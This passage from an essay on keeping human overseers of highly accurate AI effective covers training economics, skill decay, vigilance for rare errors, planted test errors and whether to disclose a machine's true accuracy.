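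Her contribution also shrinks much faster than the machine's error rate. If the machine improves from 98 to 99.9 percent, its mistakes become 20 times rarer. Under the same assumptions, her contribution becomes almost 500 times smaller, or about one extra right answer in 200,000. She would need much stronger evidence to overrule the machine and would almost never have it.

A useless overseer can do harm by being there. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, so the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. An overseer who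 suspects she was given the job to take the blame has little reason to do it well.

This argument is stronger against asking people to approve a machine's decisions one by one than against having them monitor its overall performance, because it assumes that the machine's accuracy stays the same. The same overseer can help to check that assumption. While the machine is right 98 percent of the time, she disagrees with 16.4 percent of its answers. If its accuracy drops to 90 percent, perhaps because a hospital has bought a new scanner, she will disagree with 22 percent. Over 1,000 questions, chance would usually move her rate of disagreement by only a percentage point or two, so the change would stand out.

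She could therefore raise the alarm even if she should almost never overrule an individual answer. That is close to what Burnham asked for, and to Article 14's requirement that overseers notice malfunctions. A total failure, like the one that went unnoticed for three points at Wimbledon, would show up much sooner. But this works only if she answers each question herself before she sees the machine's answer. If she decides the job is a formality and starts agreeing by default, her rate of disagreement will fall towards zero and stay there even when the machine fails.

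## Keeping overseers skilled and attentive

A hospital or software company that wants people to catch the mistakes of a machine that outperforms them needs those people to enter the field, keep their skills and stay attentive while checking its work. A good machine can undermine all three by taking over the work that used to pay for training, leaving people with less practice, and making so few mistakes that people stop looking for them. Each problem has remedies, but most come from jobs where no machine outperformed the people.

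### Who pays for training

Junior lawyers and analysts have traditionally received training in exchange for doing dull work for less pay than it was worth. Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, model what happens when AI does that work instead. In their model, the trainee has no money for fees and can't credibly promise to pay later, so the senior professional teaches gradually and keeps most of what the trainee produces in the meantime.

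A simplified version shows how AI can break this arrangement. Let *x* be the trainee's output as a share of an expert's, and suppose that trainees work unpaid and the interest rate is 10 percent a year. A trainee could leave at any time and earn *x* a year from then on, so staying is worthwhile only if *x* grows by at least 10 percent a year. A senior who wants as much unpaid work as possible teaches just fast enough to meet that rate. If the trainee starts at *x*₀, training lasts 10 × ln(1/*x*₀) years. Discounted to the start of training, the senior's gain is worth 10*x*₀ × ln(1/*x*₀) years of an expert's output.

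The senior gains most by teaching a share *x*₀ of 1/*e*, or 37 percent, at once and spreading the rest over ten years. AI makes no difference until it can do the work of someone above that level. A trainee then has to start at a higher level to be of any use.

| Level of work AI can do | Trainee starts at | Training lasts | Senior's gain, in years of expert output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 37% of an expert's | 37% | 10.0 years | 3.7 |
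| 50% | 50% | 6.9 years | 3.5 |
| 80% | 80% | 2.2 years | 1.8 |
| 90% | 90% | 1.1 years | 0.9 |

Faster training helps trainees, but seniors may gain so little that they stop taking them on. AI can also make experts more productive, which gives seniors more to teach. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) explains that apprenticeships are sure to remain worthwhile if a fully trained person using AI produces more than *e* (about 2.7) times what AI produces alone. They can remain worthwhile below that ratio too. If AI reached the 80 percent level but also doubled experts' output, the ratio would be 2.5 and the senior's gain would rise to 7.3.

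If juniors' work no longer covers the cost of training them, someone else has to pay. Employers are reluctant because rivals can hire the people they train. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* argues that firms used to accept this risk because juniors did valuable work before they left. Kellogg Insight suggests that trainees could accept lower pay for a long time after qualifying, or that governments could offer grants or loans, but notes that either would be costly. Universities could also teach more, so that graduates start above AI's level. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expects people to pay for practice in simulations, which AI could make cheap and realistic.

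Brookings' *To save entry-level jobs from AI, look to the medical residency model* proposes that law and other professions copy hospitals, where learning under supervision is the main purpose of a junior doctor's job. Radiology already has such training posts, which may be one reason they kept filling while students worried about AI. But a training post doesn't guarantee a job afterwards, and many UK radiology departments have frozen hiring.

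Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, give an economic reason for the public to pay to keep overseers skilled. In their model, people who study a problem learn something useful to themselves and add a little to common knowledge, but they consider only their own benefit when deciding how hard to study. Accurate AI advice replaces much of that benefit, so they study less and common knowledge shrinks. If effort responds strongly enough to incentives, common knowledge can eventually disappear.

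"Strongly enough" is a strict condition. In the model, the burden of effort *e* is *e*^α/α, so effort is proportional to its return raised to the power 1/(α − 1). The trap exists only if that power is above 4, which means a 10 percent higher return would raise effort by at least 46 percent. Effort in short laboratory tasks responds to pay far more weakly than that. Decisions about years of study may respond more strongly, but *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) notes that nobody has measured this response for the model.

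In the model, accurate AI reduces common knowledge even with a weaker response, so the case for subsidies doesn't depend on a collapse. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations. That omission matters here because apprenticeships provide older people who pass on what they know.

### Whether expertise still pays

Students would have more reason to train if expertise still helped people who work with AI. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Hitzig, Massenkoff and colleagues analysed about 400,000 sessions in which people directed the company's coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read each session and rated how much the person seemed to know about the task. The researchers compared sessions that matched in type of work, estimated value, subject and month.

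| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users and above |
|---|---|---|
| Success confirmed by evidence such as passing tests | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |

In sessions that ran into trouble, novices reached a confirmed success 4 percent of the time and experts 15 percent. Novices also abandoned 19 percent of these sessions without producing any code, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. Knowing the subject seems to have mattered more than being a programmer. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had a confirmed success 34 percent of the time and people in other jobs 29 percent.

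The expertise rating may exaggerate these gaps because it depended partly on whether the user corrected the agent or the reverse. A competent person could look like a novice if the session went badly. Anthropic also sells the agent and benefits if people believe that skilled users get more out of it.

Most of the gain came from moving from novice to intermediate, and experts did only slightly better than intermediates. This gives students a good reason to learn a subject but less reason to master it. However, these measures can't detect mistakes that nobody noticed, and an overseer's deeper knowledge should matter most for catching those.

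### Practising without the machine

People who have learned a skill can still lose it. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation that pays to keep its staff able to find errors without an automated checker. Human skill is less useful while a better checker is working, so the organisation spends less on practice. In their numerical example, replacing the least informative checker with the most informative one raises error detection from 86.8 to 99.3 percent. But when the checker first fails, staff who had the most informative one find only 21.5 percent of errors, compared with 75.0 percent for staff who had the least informative one.

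These figures illustrate the model and don't come from a real workplace, but they show why planning to retrain people after a failure isn't enough. If skill fades by 10 percent a period and new training takes four periods to help, the organisation must start with 37 percent more skill than it needs.

Pilots and nuclear reactor operators have faced this problem for decades. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand during ordinary flights, because it had seen more handling errors. A study of 126 airline pilots, which Gan and Gan cite, found that recent practice predicted a good manual landing approach better than total experience did. Skilled pilots may choose to fly by hand more often, so the study can't prove that practice caused the difference.

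A policy that only encourages practice is hard to enforce. A government audit in 2016 found that the regulator could not easily tell how often pilots flew by hand. The rules for reactor operators are stricter. An American operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also take a practical test every year and rehearse specified emergencies.

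However, hours at the controls may preserve the wrong skill for an overseer. Another study that Gan and Gan cite found that pilots who relied on automation retained their manual control better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. Overseers depend mainly on thinking skills, so they need practice at judging cases, including unusual ones.

Practicing without a machine also means giving up its help. Going by the detection rates in the Swedish breast-screening trial, a hospital that screened one woman in 20 without AI to keep its radiologists in practice would miss about 3 more of every 1,000 cancers. It could avoid most of that harm by running the software after the radiologist had recorded her own reading. She would get practice and immediate feedback, and the patient would still benefit from the software, though the reading would still take up the radiologist's time.

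Go professionals can study in the same way, by playing a game and then reviewing it with an engine. They improved after engines became available, which is encouraging, but nobody has compared players who review their own moves with players who look up the answer first. The Turkish school experiment suggests that a machine harms students' learning less when it gives hints than when it gives answers.

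### Explaining an AI's proof on video

Mathematicians and computer scientists now receive proofs they could not have written. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes OpenAI's release of 372 results in October 2026, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof read like something by "someone who's on psychedelics". Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, had confirmed this proof and some of the others, but almost no human had yet understood any of them.

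A researcher can therefore publish a correct and important proof without learning anything from it. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, allows authors to use AI, but for 2027 they must send a video explaining each paper to show that they understand it. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says the organisers feared talks by people who could not answer basic questions about their own results.

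Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, at least one human author must present the paper in a video and be visible in it. The video should last 20 to 30 minutes, and a paper without one counts as withdrawn. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. This gives authors a direct incentive to study a proof that a machine found.

The incentive has gaps because reviewers don't have to watch the videos, and an author could rehearse an explanation that an AI system had written. Answers to live questions would be harder to fake, but asking them would take more of the reviewers' time. STOC's public list contains 1,665 papers, twice as many as in each of the two previous years. At 25 minutes each, the videos would take about 694 hours to watch, or 7 hours per person if the committee's 99 members divided them equally. The organisers call the rule an experiment, and the first decisions are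 due in February 2027.

### Why people miss rare errors

A skilled overseer can still miss an error because errors are rare. In experiments where people search pictures for a target, they find a smaller share of targets when 2 percent of pictures contain one than when 50 percent do. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects and become less willing to say that a target is there.

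Making people search longer or more thoroughly has rarely stopped them from missing rare targets more often than common ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several failed attempts: showing people which parts of a picture they had not looked at, making them wait before answering, and splitting each picture in two. Filming people improved their detection overall, but the gap between rare and common targets remained.

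Becker's team instead planted extra targets. Students searched for a T or an O among similar letters, and the T and the O each appeared in 10 percent of the ordinary pictures. Adding 50 pictures with planted targets to 150 ordinary ones raised the share of ordinary targets found from 68.0 to 75.6 percent in one experiment and from 68.7 to 74.4 percent in another, while false alarms stayed rare.

The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When every planted target was a T, students found no more Os than before. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at letters resembling the target they had seen most often, but did not look at more letters in total. Planting errors therefore seems to change what people look for more than how hard they try. An employer that plants only errors it already knows about may leave overseers just as likely to miss a new kind.

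The students also saw far more planted targets than most employers could use. The extra pictures raised the share of pictures containing a target from 20 to 40 percent.

### Planted errors at work

For years, airports have used software that inserts an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a passenger's bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before returning to work if they catch too few of these fake threats. Becker and colleagues cite research in which screeners at airports with the system detected more threats than those at airports without it, and screeners found the work more engaging. The two groups of airports may have differed in other ways, and much of the performance data is secret.

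Suppose an overseer checks 1,000 cases and one contains a real error. A careful check takes her a minute, which she values at 50 pence, and finds 90 percent of errors. A quick glance finds none. Her employer pays £30 for each error she catches. The table shows what happens if the employer also plants errors in 19 of the cases.

| | Errors that need a careful check | Expected return to one careful check | Bonus that would make checking worthwhile |
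|---|---|---|---|
| Real error only | 1 in 1,000 | 2.7 pence | £556 |
| 19 planted errors as well | 20 in 1,000 | 54 pence | £28 |
| 19 planted errors, a third obvious at a glance | About 14 in 1,000 | 37 pence | £41 |

With the planted errors, the £30 bonus just covers her effort. The employer must still spend about £500 on bonuses, on average, to make 1,000 careful checks worthwhile, whether it pays £556 for one rare catch or £28 for each of many. But planting errors makes her bonus income fairly steady, whereas without them she would usually work through hundreds of cases without earning a bonus.

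Planting errors also lets the employer see which overseers are checking. Over 5,000 cases, an overseer who finds 90 percent of errors will catch about 86 of the 95 planted ones, while one who finds 60 percent will catch about 57. Five real errors would be too few to tell the two apart reliably, and the employer might never learn about the real errors that overseers missed.

The last row of the table describes a realistic worry. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated planted images from their own airport. They judged that 34 percent had a visible flaw or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 8 percent for images inside a bag and 65 percent for images among loose items in a tray. With flaws this common, screeners could learn to spot fakes instead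 of threats.

Screeners at that airport caught 88 percent of the planted images. But airport screeners missed more than 70 percent of mock weapons and explosives in an undercover operation cited by Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*. The two figures come from different tests, but they suggest that catching most planted errors is weak evidence of safety.

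Planted errors can also make an overseer too suspicious. Suppose her careful checks wrongly flag 1 percent of the machine's correct answers, or about 10 in 1,000. With planted errors included, about 18 of her 28 flags are right, so she has good reason to trust them. Once the employer removes the planted errors, fewer than 1 in 10 of the remaining flags is right. If she could overrule the machine, she would spoil about ten correct answers for each error she fixed. Planted errors therefore suit overseers who send the answers they doubt to someone else for a second check.

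### Timing, pay and rest

Asking overseers to commit to an answer before they see the machine's makes it harder for them to agree by default. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a procedure for checking AI in science, combines this with a planted error. A person first establishes the right answer independently, then introduces one known mistake and records whether the AI system finds it. Doing the whole task again takes up most of the time the machine saves, but an organisation could instead ask for this on a random sample of cases.

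A bonus for catching errors needs a deduction for false alarms, or overseers will flag everything. Paying overseers more when the machine does well could protect morale, as the robot-arm experiments suggest, but it wouldn't make anyone search for an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases. It could even discourage overseers from reporting errors if the employer measured the machine's performance by the number they reported.

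Little evidence from real workplaces supports shorter shifts. In laboratory tests, people watching for rare signals get worse after about half an hour, and airports often limit screening sessions to 20 or 30 minutes. But Taylor-Phillips and colleagues examined mammograms from 1.07 million women, read by 360 specialists in England, and found that the specialists detected as many cancers late in a session as at the start, even after 200 women's scans. As a session went on, the share of women called back for further tests fell from 4.66 to 3.24 percent, and the time spent per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55.

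A similar study in Norway did find a small fall in cancers detected, about 5 percent over the first 100 cases. The English specialists also chose when to rest, so those who felt tired could stop. Their results support letting people choose their own breaks, but are weaker evidence about overseers who have to keep up with a machine that never pauses. Those overseers' work is more like that of the wartime radar operators in whom researchers first noticed the problem.

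Better displays can speed up checking without making it more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tested a display that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not detectably more accurate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They were confident while missing hidden faults, because they ran general checks instead of tests designed to expose a particular fault. Such people may already be trying hard, so teaching them how to check would help more than giving them an incentive.

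### Using a weaker machine or hiding its quality

If an accurate machine makes people careless, a less accurate one might keep them attentive. Acemoglu and colleagues offer the most ambitious version of this idea. In their model, people are best off with AI of intermediate accuracy, because very accurate advice destroys too much shared knowledge. A regulator could reduce accuracy by adding random noise to the advice. The best policy in the model withholds AI advice completely until knowledge recovers, then permanently limits its accuracy.

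This depends heavily on people being the main source of new knowledge. The three economists show that common knowledge no longer disappears if AI can add to it, though accurate advice may still do harm. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* calls the assumption increasingly hard to defend, and the 372 mathematical results illustrate why. It also considers deliberately imprecise AI unworkable in most cases, both for political reasons and because a company that made its system's advice less precise would lose customers to competitors.

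The direct evidence is also weak, because the small advantage that Dell'Acqua's recruiters had with a weaker machine may have been due to chance. Even if a hospital told its staff that it was using a weaker machine to keep them alert, it could find that choice hard to justify to patients whose tumours the machine missed.

Keeping the better machine and paying for practice seems better. In Gan and Gan's example, an organisation with the best checker adds about 15 percent to its combined cost of practice and errors if it ensures that staff would catch at least half of all errors during a failure. Employers can also choose machines whose mistakes are easier to locate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent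 of the other's.

Hiding how good a machine is would do less harm than making it worse, because patients would still get the better machine. Overseers who underrated it would probably check it more, but they would also overrule it more, which can easily make the results worse than the machine's own. Hiding its quality therefore makes most sense when overseers can raise an alarm but can't overrule the machine.

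The deception would also be hard to keep up wherever people learn the results. Suppose an employer says that a machine is right 90 percent of the time when the true figure is 98 percent. In 100 cases, an overseer would expect about ten errors but see about two. If the 90 percent figure were true, the chance of seeing two or fewer would be only about 0.2 percent. If she realized this, she might doubt everything else the employer said about the machine, including real warnings. Concealing the machine's accuracy is also hard to reconcile with the EU's requirement that overseers be able to understand a system's abilities and limits.

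An employer can keep people alert without lying to them. Airport screeners, for example, know that some of the threats they see are fake, but not which ones. An employer can also openly withhold the machine's answer until the overseer has given her own. It can tell her the machine's true error rate and which kinds of cases the machine most often gets wrong.

### What has worked with better machines

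Researchers have tried only a few of these measures with machines that clearly outperform the people using them, including having Go players study with engines, sharing pay among people who work beside a fast robot arm, and giving students chatbots that offer hints instead of answers. The results were encouraging for playing, working or learning, but none shows that people got better at catching a superior machine's mistakes. STOC's video rule applies to proofs beyond most authors' abilities, but it has no results yet.

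The rest of the evidence comes from other settings. Airport screeners and the students searching for letters looked for targets that any attentive person could recognise, and the English mammogram study did not involve AI. Autopilots fly precisely, but pilots train for situations where they are expected to outperform the autopilot. The training subsidies and guaranteed posts are proposals based on economic reasoning or on medicine before AI.

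Planted errors may be the hardest measure to transfer. Someone has to create mistakes that resemble the machine's real ones, and a machine that outperforms everyone may make mistakes nobody would think of. The attack on KataGo, in which a person learned to exploit a flaw that a program had found, suggests that employers could use other software to find the machine's real failures and plant those.
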